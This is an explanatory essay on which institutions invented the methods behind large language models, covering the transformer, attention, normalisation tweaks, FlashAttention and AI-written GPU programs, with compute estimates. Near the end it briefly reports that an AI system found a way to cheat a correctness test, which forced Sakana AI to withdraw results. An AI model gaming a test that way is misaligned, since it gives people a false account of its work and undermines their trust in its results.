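A company can train the largest model of its year using only other people's methods. Cottier and colleagues therefore studied which methods large language models use. They took methods from a published survey of such models and traced each to the earliest paper that introduced it. Then they checked which methods appeared in the ten models trained with the most compute among those with adequate public documentation in June 2023. The ten include Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA, but not GPT-4, because OpenAI had disclosed too little about it.

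Cottier and colleagues list 26 company-affiliated methods that appeared in at least one of the ten models. They credit 14 to Google (not counting DeepMind), five to OpenAI and three to Meta. If each use of a method in a model counts as one adoption, Google's methods had 55 adoptions, OpenAI's 19 and Meta's 13.

Google's lead depends partly on the list counting parts of a single invention separately. The transformer paper supplies three of the 26 entries: the general design, its encoder-decoder form and its way of marking the position of each token. All ten models are transformers, so the general design alone accounts for ten of Google's 55 adoptions. Developers also know their own inventions best, which should raise the counts for Google, DeepMind and Meta, since they built six of the ten models. OpenAI built none of them, so all 19 adoptions of its methods were by other organisations. Cottier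 and colleagues urge particular caution with these results because the choice of methods, origins and models is somewhat arbitrary.

The adoption counts cannot be used to calculate universities' share of the research, because Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies and excluded methods with only academic affiliations, such as Adam. Those methods are listed in the full dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023). They also excluded weight decay, a standard way to keep parameters small, because its origins may go back to statistical methods much older than deep learning.

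Joint work counts towards the company's total, so Google gets credit for layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a workable range. Geoffrey Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto, and his two co-authors on the paper were at the university.

Barnett included purely academic work, and by his labels universities introduced about a fifth of the methods. Crediting them with the disputed papers as well would not give them a majority. The best available evidence therefore suggests that companies introduced most of the methods in large language models. This does not show that the methods needed a lot of computing power, because some of them, including the transformer, took very few chips to develop.

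### Researchers who moved and results that stayed secret

In 2013 Hinton sold a startup from his university lab to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Many other researchers have also moved from universities to companies. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. It found that 48% of them worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Most of the recent growth in these moves came from young researchers joining firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old, which excludes OpenAI.

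New AI PhDs have also moved toward industry. In 2011, about 41% took jobs in industry and 42% in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. These are Stanford figures, cited by Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*.

If a researcher leaves a university for a company and invents a method a year later, the method counts as the company's, although a university provided the training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not account for this. Ideas also spread between universities and companies without researchers changing jobs. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods, tools and datasets mentioned in language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022. They found that university and company research had grown more alike and that knowledge passed in both directions. In such a field, the employer listed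 on the first paper to present an idea is a poor guide to where all its parts came from.

Publication counts understate companies' share of research because companies keep some of their work secret. Researchers in the Census-linked study who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average after the move and obtained more than six times as many patents. Stanford HAI counted 19 company papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six among those of 2024, though the 2024 figure may change as citations accumulate. Companies' share of notable models kept growing over the same period, so they more likely published less of their best work than ran out of ideas.

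Companies also share less when they publish. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models and found that 81% of university-only teams released their code. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about 49% of company-only teams did, though the exact gap is uncertain because the sample was so small.

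Joint papers and researchers who change employers make the companies' contribution look larger than it was, while secrecy makes it look smaller. Nobody has measured these biases well enough to correct for them. Secrecy probably matters more for recent inventions, so the older record is a better guide to what universities can do.

### Compute, pay and data

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the companies' rise partly to compute. Their natural experiment is good evidence that the success of deep learning drew firms into AI research, since they found no such effect at software engineering conferences or when they reran the analysis as if the breakthrough had come in 2009. It is weaker evidence that compute was a cause, because deep learning also made AI research more profitable, and firms would have wanted to hire AI researchers even if chips had cost nothing. Large technology firms gained far more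 than other large companies, which fits the compute explanation, but the technology firms also had more useful data and paid researchers more.

Besiroglu and colleagues used the words in abstracts to test whether compute was linked to the share of papers by university-only teams. They counted terms such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "expensive" across about 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these terms in a subfield was associated with a 1.7% fall in that share. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%.

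That is a correlation, and the word list is a crude tool for studying efficiency because it includes "memory", "latency" and "costs", which one would expect in a paper about using less compute. FlashAttention, a university invention that makes better use of a GPU's memory, would count as evidence of compute-intensive research.

The difference in pay is easier to document. In the Census-linked study, the earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. In academia they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The earnings of researchers who left permanently for industry rose 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. Universities could therefore still lose researchers to companies even if a government gave them as many chips as companies have.

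Companies also collect large private datasets through their business and employ engineers to keep big clusters running, whereas a doctoral student often works alone or in a small team. Besiroglu and colleagues add that small improvements in a well-explored area are valuable to companies but offer academics few of the new insights they look for. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million, so a method that made them 5% cheaper would have saved $24 million, though a student might struggle to base a thesis on it. A compute cap would reduce companies' advantage in chips, but not their advantages in pay and data or their stronger motive to look for small savings.

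## The transformer and other architecture changes developed on small machines

The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. They also had skilled colleagues, earlier designs to build on and time to experiment, and they borrowed the transformer's central mechanism from a university group.

### Step-by-step processing in LSTMs

Before 2017, most neural systems for language were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At step t it calculates the new state h from the current token x and the previous state:

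hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information from early in a long text, because every step partly overwrites the state. The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a separate memory controlled by gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. In the usual version,

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

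If a memory value is 2, the new information is 1, the forget gate is 0.9 and the input gate is 0.5, the memory becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3. A value can last for hundreds of steps when the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0. A third gate sets how much of the memory enters the hidden state.

The gates depend on the previous hidden state, so a chip cannot start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. It can process several sentences in parallel, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, points out that memory limits how many long sentences fit. A GPU therefore leaves much of its computing power unused.

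### Attention in a Montreal translation system

In 2014, neural translation systems typically used two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suspected that this compression made the systems do badly on long sentences. Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's group at the Université de Montréal. Cho had no background in translation when Bengio suggested the problem to him. In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, he describes how Bahdanau came in one morning with the idea and sketched it on paper.

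Their system keeps the encoder's state for every source word and combines these states using a mechanism called attention. Before the decoder writes each word of the translation, a small network scores how relevant each source word is. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the states.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained models with and without attention on the same public English–French data, for about five days each. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations, the model with attention scored 26.8, compared with 17.8 for the one without. Some of the gain may have come from its new encoder, which read each sentence in both directions. Longer training raised the attention model's score to 28.5, below the 33.3 of Moses, a conventional translation system. On sentences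 that contained only words in the attention model's vocabulary, it scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for Moses.

The Montreal system was still recurrent, so it had the same speed problem as other recurrent networks.

### How the transformer removes recurrence

Vaswani and colleagues let the tokens of a text attend directly to one another. For each token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens to decide how much of each one's value to pass on:

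Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query.

In a small example with d = 4, the three tokens are "Maria", "says" and "she", and the query for "she" is (2, 0, 0, 1). These query values are invented for the example, but a real network learns them.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax |
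|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| says | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| she | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total, so the weight for "Maria" is 7.39/(7.39 + 1 + 2.72), or about 0.67. The output for "she" is 0.67 times the value of "Maria" plus 0.09 times that of "says" plus 0.24 times its own, so it includes information about whom the pronoun refers to. Dividing by √d offsets the larger scores that longer queries and keys produce. Without it, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and training would hardly change the weights.

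The other two tokens have their own queries, and QKᵀ is a table of all nine scores. No entry depends on another, so a chip can calculate the whole table in a single matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. The million scores for a 1,000-token text can also be calculated in parallel. When training a model to predict the next token, the program gives zero weight to later tokens, so the model can learn from every position at once without access to the tokens it has to predict. It still has to generate new text one token at a time.

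A self-attention layer can also take fewer operations than a recurrent layer. With n tokens and d numbers per token, self-attention takes on the order of n²d operations and recurrence takes on the order of nd². When d = 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but more for sequences longer than 512 tokens.

The attention formula does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position. They run eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel so that a token can draw on different parts of the text for different purposes. After attention, each token passes separately through a small feed-forward network.

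### Eight chips and two language pairs

The team trained a base model for 12 hours and a big model for three and a half days, both on eight Nvidia P100 chips. The table compares them with the strongest earlier systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
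| Google's mixture-of-experts model | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook's ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates from these results that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 20- to 50-fold. That estimate compares the transformer with ensembles, which use several times the compute of a single model for a small improvement. The base transformer outscored the best single model on German with a sixth of the compute, and the big transformer did so on French with about a fifth. Measured against single models, the gain was therefore at least sixfold on German and about fivefold on French. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it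 was already clear at this size.

Barnett's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the paper is probably too low. The two language pairs needed separate models, so the four final runs took about 5.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the paper's figures, not counting ablations.

### What Google supplied besides chips

The Google team used public collections of 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs, so these results did not require private data. Many of the components also came from outside Google. Besides attention, the team used a tokenization method from the University of Edinburgh, and an update rule and a normalization method that researchers at the University of Toronto helped develop.

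A university would have found the team harder to match. A footnote in the paper describes what each of the eight authors did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer contributed the scaled attention formula and the multiple attention heads. Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". Llion Jones wrote the first codebase. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an intern from the University of Toronto, helped build its replacement, which, according to the footnote, led to much better results and faster research.

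The team could also learn from earlier designs. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S had dropped recurrence, but information took more steps to travel between distant words than in the transformer. Uszkoreit had worked on a smaller self-attention model in 2016. By his account, the first transformers only matched LSTMs, and the decisive improvement came after Shazeer joined and wrote his own version of the code. Another group with the same chips and the same basic idea could easily have stopped at a model no better than an LSTM.

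In a conference talk that VentureBeat reported, Jones emphasised the team's freedom. He said the project grew out of lunch conversations and whiteboard sketches, and that managers did not pressure the team to work on a particular project or publish a certain number of papers. He has a reason to stress this, because he now recruits researchers to his company, Sakana AI, by promising similar freedom. But his account fits the footnote, in which the work starts with one researcher's proposal.

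Knowledge of hardware also helped. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), an unsigned summary of a panel discussion, Jones called the transformer an engineering breakthrough and said the team had asked how to make the matrix multiplications as big as possible for Google's chips. He also said that processing a thousand words at once makes training a thousand times faster, which overstates the benefit because recurrent networks could already process many sentences in parallel.

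### Smaller changes to the transformer and its training

Researchers have since replaced several parts of the 2017 transformer design. Most of the replacements take only a few lines of code, and their inventors tested them on little hardware.

**Adam and AdamW.** Training calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how a small change in it would affect the error. Adam, which Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto introduced in 2014, keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the parameter by

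−learning rate × m/√v

With Adam, if one parameter's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's at 10, both move by the same amount, so a single learning rate suits very different parameters. AdamW corrects how Adam handles weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Programmers usually added this shrinkage to the gradient, so Adam's division by √v weakened it for parameters with large gradients. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg applied the shrinkage separately. By Barnett's figures, they tested this on hardware about a third as fast as one H100. His catalogue has no entry for Adam.

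**Layer normalisation and RMSNorm.** Values in a deep network can grow or shrink from layer to layer until training becomes unstable. Layer normalisation, from the Toronto group and Google, subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4) becomes (−1, 1). Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich at the University of Edinburgh found that the subtraction was unnecessary. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which for (2, 4) is √((2² + 4²)/2) = 3.16, giving (0.63, 1.26). Both methods then multiply by learned factors. Zhang and Sennrich tested RMSNorm with computing power equivalent to about a seventh of an H100.

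**SwiGLU.** The transformer's feed-forward network expands each token's list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the list again. In 2020, Shazeer, then still at Google, tried expanding it in two ways and multiplying the results:

F₁(x) × swish(F₂(x))

Swish is a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. F₂ thus controls how much of F₁ passes through. Shazeer did not explain why this works better, so the only evidence for it came from experiments. The experiments used 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the equivalent of one and a half H100s.

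**Multi-query and grouped-query attention.** A transformer generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and rereads them for each new one. In long texts, this reading can take longer than the arithmetic. Shazeer's 2019 multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all heads, which saves the most memory but can lower quality. Grouped-query attention, which other Google researchers published in 2023, shares each set among a few heads. With 32 heads and eight sets, it cuts the stored memory to a quarter, compared with a thirty-second for multi-query attention.

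Barnett estimates that the work on grouped-query attention used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP on hardware equal to 2.2 H100s, and gives no figure for multi-query attention. The Google team converted models the company had already trained, and Barnett's figure doesn't appear to include that earlier training. Google had released those models publicly, so a small lab could have started with them too.

At their rated speed, eight H100s could run the AdamW experiments in under 40 minutes and the grouped-query experiments in under three days. Two of these four projects came from universities and two from Google, so who owned the machine made little difference to whether the work was feasible. A small model is enough to show the benefit of each one.

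Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, measured how easily such benefits can be detected. They trained a transformer with 223 million parameters five times, each for an eighth of the full training period. The loss averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. With SwiGLU it averaged 2.127, an improvement of 11 standard deviations. RMSNorm improved it by three standard deviations. By the 6ND rule, each short run would take about 12 minutes on eight H100s.

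### Changes that failed in later tests

Looking only at successful methods makes small experiments seem more reliable than they are. Many proposed changes improved a small model in the original paper but were not widely adopted. If most changes that look promising in small tests turn out not to be useful, the small amount of computing power used to test SwiGLU is a poor guide to how much is needed to find another improvement like it.

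Narang and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 changes with the same code, data and settings. Most did not help. Those that did were mostly simple, like SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase. The last group suggests that some reported gains depend on details of the code. Shazeer was also a co-author of the study, which may have slightly favored his SwiGLU, although Meta and others have since adopted it.

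To test whether poor tuning explained some of the failures, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a disappointing design that applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the design's first result, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. The team also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with larger models and 19 changes, most of them newer. Their baseline already included RMSNorm, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention and rotary position embedding, which they describe as the standard design. They judged models by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce at least one apparent effect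 about 62% of the time, so they used a stricter threshold.

Only two changes, Softpick and HybridNorm, qualified as improvements at 1.2 billion parameters. Softpick sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm rearranges the normalisation steps. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts.

Results from small models were still a good guide to whether a change would help. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained a larger model with each of seven promising changes, and all seven beat the unmodified model. Two changes that had hurt the smaller model also hurt the larger one. All seven comparisons relied on the same single run of the unmodified model, so an unusually poor run would have made every change look better than it was. But the smallest gain was 0.9 percentage points, while repeated runs of the smaller model had varied by only about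 0.2.

Results from the small models were poor predictors of which change would help most. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and the new leader was a combination whose benefit at 1.2 billion parameters had been too small to distinguish from chance. Loss was also not always a reliable guide to benchmark accuracy, since replacing softmax with a different function raised loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 percentage points.

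A small lab could run enough experiments to find improvements despite this failure rate. One full pretraining run in Narang and colleagues' study took roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so eight H100s at rated speed could complete 40 such runs, one for each change, in less than three days. Each Tencent run took about 16 hours on one eight-chip machine at 1.2 billion parameters, and three days on two such machines at 3 billion. A small group could test every idea at the smaller size and the best few at the larger in weeks or months.

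It could not rule out failures that appear only in much larger models. HybridNorm worked at 1.2 billion parameters and failed at 3 billion, and another method might fail only at 100 billion. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly five years on eight H100s at rated speed.

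## FlashAttention and other methods that fit the hardware better

A faster way of doing the same calculation leaves a network's output unchanged apart from rounding, so it avoids a risk of architecture changes, which can work in a small model and fail in a large one. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published in 2022. It calculates the transformer's attention formula exactly and takes slightly more operations than the usual method, but it runs several times faster because it moves less data.

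### Why ordinary attention waits for memory

A GPU has a large, slow main memory and many small, fast memories next to its processing units. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the main memory of Nvidia's A100 holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of the chip's 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of fast memory. Together, these fast memories deliver about 19 terabytes a second but hold only about 21 megabytes.

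For a text of N tokens, ordinary attention calculates an N × N table of scores and writes it to main memory. It then reads the table back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those again to average the values. In one test on an A100 GPU, Dao and colleagues ran attention with 16 heads on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Together the tables had about a billion entries. At two bytes each, they took up 2.1 gigabytes, a hundred times what the chip's fast memory can hold. Calculating the output and the gradients moved 40.3 gigabytes and took 41.7 milliseconds. At the A100's memory speed, moving that much data takes 20 to 27 milliseconds alone.

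Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. Many of these approximations were no faster in practice, because their designers had focused on the number of operations and largely ignored memory traffic.

### Tiling and the running softmax

FlashAttention never writes the full table of attention scores to main memory. It loads a block of keys and values into fast memory and goes through the queries block by block. For each pair of blocks, it calculates one tile of the table, adds the tile's contribution to the output and discards it.

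Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total for the whole row of scores, and the program has processed only part of the row. To avoid numbers too large for the chip to store, programs also first subtract the row's largest score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged. That largest score may be in a block the program has not reached.

The solution is to keep three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the unfinished output (O). When a block with scores s and values v arrives, the program updates them:

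m_new = max(m, largest s)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + Σ e^(s − m_new) × v

The factor e^(m − m_new) converts the earlier totals to the new maximum. After the last block, the program divides O by ℓ. (The 2022 version divides after every block, and its successor postponed the division to save work.)

Suppose a query's scores with four tokens are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the tokens' values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the program handles two tokens at a time.

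| | Block 1 (scores 1 and 3) | Block 2 (scores 2 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score so far, m | 3 | 5 |
| Exponentials, e^(s − m) | 0.135 and 1 | 0.050 and 1 |
| Factor for earlier totals | – | e^(3 − 5) = 0.135 |
| Running sum, ℓ | 1.135 | 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203 |
| Running output, O | 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35 | 0.135 × 21.35 + 0.050 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 44.38 |

The result is 44.38/1.203, or 36.9. Applying softmax to all four scores at once gives the same answer.

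Training uses the attention weights a second time, in the backward pass that calculates the gradients. Ordinary attention stores the whole table for this. FlashAttention stores only the output and the final m and ℓ for each query, and recalculates each tile when needed. In the test above, this raised the number of operations by 13%, but recalculating the tiles was faster than fetching them from main memory.

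Dao and colleagues also worked out how the memory traffic grows. If each key has d numbers and the fast memory holds M numbers, ordinary attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers and FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M. The keys and values contain about Nd numbers, so they fill the fast memory about Nd/M times. Each time, the program reads all the queries, another Nd numbers, for a total of about N²d²/M. With d = 64 and M at about 50,000, d²/M is about a twelfth.

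This estimate ignores constant factors, but the measured saving was similar. In the test, traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Traffic still grows with the square of the text's length. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory.

### How much faster training became

Attention is only part of a transformer, so whole training runs sped up less than attention did, and the speedup depended on the code FlashAttention was compared with. On eight A100s, the smallest GPT-2 model took 9.5 days to train with Hugging Face's widely used code, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron code and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. The gain was smaller over the Nvidia code that held the speed record for training BERT, which took 20.0 minutes, compared with 17.4 minutes for FlashAttention.

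The memory savings also made longer texts practical. With FlashAttention, training GPT-2 on passages of 4,096 tokens took 3.6 days, less time than training on passages of 1,024 took with Megatron. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that FlashAttention saves even more when combined with grouped-query attention, which leaves fewer keys and values to move.

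### Company work behind a university invention

Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), at Nvidia, introduced the running softmax in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*. They proved that keeping a running maximum and sum gives the right answer, and tested the method on one V100 chip, where softmax alone ran up to 1.3 times faster. They suggested that merging softmax with the calculation before it would save another memory access, but expected this to be harder. FlashAttention merges softmax with the calculations before and after it.

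In December 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google published a way to calculate attention without storing the full table. Barnett estimates that their experiments took 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on hardware with about an eighth of the capacity of one H100. They aimed to save memory, whereas Dao and colleagues organised the whole calculation around reducing memory traffic. The FlashAttention team discussed the Google algorithm with its inventors. It also started from Nvidia's attention code, which Young-Jun Ko, who wrote it, explained to the team. The universities needed few chips of their own, but they benefited a great deal from what companies had published and were willing to explain.

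Barnett estimates that the FlashAttention experiments used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on hardware equal to about eight A100s. At 30% of their rated speed, those chips would need a little under ten days, about as long as the two main GPT-2 runs with FlashAttention took. His figure therefore probably leaves out the comparison runs, which trained the same two models with Hugging Face's and Nvidia's code. Including them would roughly triple the total, but eight H100s could still do that much computation in under three days at rated speed.

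### Why these methods take little compute to test

Most of that compute went into demonstrating the benefit. To test a new attention program, a researcher compares its output with that of a slower program known to be correct, then times the new program to see whether it is faster. One timing test of a later version, FlashAttention-3, took 3.5 milliseconds and 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP. The experiments for the original transformer took 17 million times as many FLOP.

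Barnett marks 13 of his 36 entries as mathematically equivalent to an older method. Eleven of those 13 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, including those that took a negligible amount, compared with seven of the other 23. Most of the 13 concern training across many chips, but FlashAttention speeds up computation within a single chip, so its inventors could test it on one.

Sanderson and colleagues count FlashAttention among the methods that help models of every size, so a small lab can both develop it and use it.

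Mathematically equivalent methods can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical error at 16-bit precision 1.7 times smaller than that of standard attention. It also presents an 8-bit version that is faster but less precise, and lists that version's effect on large training runs as an open question.

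### New versions for new chips

Dao, who was affiliated with Princeton and Stanford, rewrote FlashAttention by himself in 2023. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second in matrix multiplications but only 19.5 trillion in other arithmetic, so *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some of the other arithmetic. It also divided the work more evenly across the chip. The new version was about twice as fast, reaching 50–73% of the A100's rated speed, compared with 25–40% for the original.

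FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the rated speed of the newer H100. That chip can fetch data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time, but only if the program schedules these jobs to overlap. In FlashAttention-3, Shah and colleagues gave the jobs to separate groups of threads and calculated softmax for one tile while the chip multiplied matrices for another. The new program calculated attention's output 1.5 to 2 times faster than FlashAttention-2 and reached up to 75% of the chip's rated speed.

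Companies became directly involved with this third version. Its authors came from Meta, Nvidia, Together AI and the consulting firm Colfax Research, as well as Princeton and Georgia Tech. Meta, Together AI and Princeton supplied the compute, and Nvidia engineers helped the authors understand how to program the chip.

On Nvidia's B200, matrix multiplication is more than twice as fast as on the H100, but the unit that calculates exponentials is no faster. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a program for the B200 that gives this unit less work. The program calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on parts of the chip that would otherwise be mostly idle. It also skips the rescaling step unless the maximum has risen enough to change the totals by a factor of more than 256. The result after the final division is still correct because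 the output and the sum use the same reference maximum. Zadouri and colleagues report up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the chip's rated speed.

| Version | Authors' institutions | Chip | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Stanford, Buffalo | A100 | 25% to 40% |
| FlashAttention-2, 2023 | Princeton, Stanford | A100 | 50% to 73% |
| FlashAttention-3, 2024 | Colfax, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton, Together AI | H100 | Up to 75% |
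| FlashAttention-4, 2026 | Princeton, Together AI, Meta, Colfax, Georgia Tech | B200 | Up to 71% |

FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. According to the team's blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia has since adopted many of the team's techniques, and the latest cuDNN is about as fast. In the post, the team thanks three companies (Together AI, Meta and xAI) and Princeton University for compute. The team needed access to a new and scarce model of chip, but not to thousands of them.

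The most recent improvement is smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a program from Meta and Colfax that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 tests. It is 1.5% slower, however, for the forward pass in models that predict the next token.

### GPU programs written by AI

Short tests with a clear measure of success also suit AI systems, which can write a program, time it and try again without human help. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had made one FlashAttention program 32% faster and sped up a matrix multiplication program used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Such measurements can go wrong, however. The same year, Sakana AI announced AI-written programs that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the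 originals, but had to withdraw some of the results because its system had found a way to cheat the correctness test.

In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent at Nvidia more freedom. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, could read documentation, run its own tests and decide what to try next. It spent seven days working on attention for the B200, exploring more than 500 ideas and keeping 40 successive versions. The final program was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. On shorter texts without the mask that hides later tokens, the differences were too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

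The agent's program had been checking whether each rescaling was necessary, which forced groups of threads to wait for one another. The agent made its largest single improvement by changing the program to calculate the rescaling factor every time and multiply by 1 when no rescaling was needed. This raised speed by 8.1% on texts without the mask.

The result shows that an agent can improve in one week on a program that took experts months. It does not show that the agent could have invented the method, because the agent could consult FlashAttention-4's source code. For three other operations, the agent had 24 hours and one B200, and its programs were 10% to 60% faster than the expert-written ones. A small lab could afford that hardware, but it would also need access to a strong coding model, which takes far more compute to train.

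*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that, in a set of unusual cases, AI-written attention programs were 1.55 times as fast as existing ones on an H100-generation chip and twice as fast on a B200-generation chip. These cases take so little time to run that most of the twofold gain came from starting the program more quickly. The new program and FlashAttention-4 did the calculation itself at nearly the same speed.

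Better programs can't make standard attention much faster. The Nvidia agent's best program ran at 1,668 TFLOP/s on a chip rated at 2,250, so even a perfect program would be only about 35% faster. If a compute cap froze the supply of chips, gains from better programs would shrink as the programs approached the chips' rated speed. Less common operations have more room for improvement. The same agent sped up Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, by as much as 4.1 times.

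### Saving memory when running or adapting a model

Other university-led methods reduce how much memory a trained model needs. The table compares four of them.

| Method | Leading institution | What it changes | Output | Hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PagedAttention, 2023 | University of California, Berkeley | Where stored keys and values are kept | Same | One to eight A100s |
| LLM.int8(), 2022 | University of Washington, with Facebook | Most calculations use 8-bit numbers | Almost the same | Equal to four A100s |
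| GPTQ, 2022 | Institute of Science and Technology Austria | Stores parameters in 3 or 4 bits | Slightly worse | One A100 |
| QLoRA, 2023 | University of Washington | Adapts a model stored in 4 bits | A new, adapted model | One 48-gigabyte GPU for the largest model |

PagedAttention is the method most like FlashAttention, because it also does not change the mathematics. A model with 13 billion parameters can need 800 kilobytes of memory to store each token's keys and values, or 1.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens. Earlier systems reserved space for the longest answer a user might get. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues at Berkeley found that only 20% to 38% of the reserved memory held useful data. Their method assigns memory in small blocks as the text grows and records where each block is, as operating systems have done for decades. Their program, vLLM, could serve two to four times as many requests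 at the same response time.

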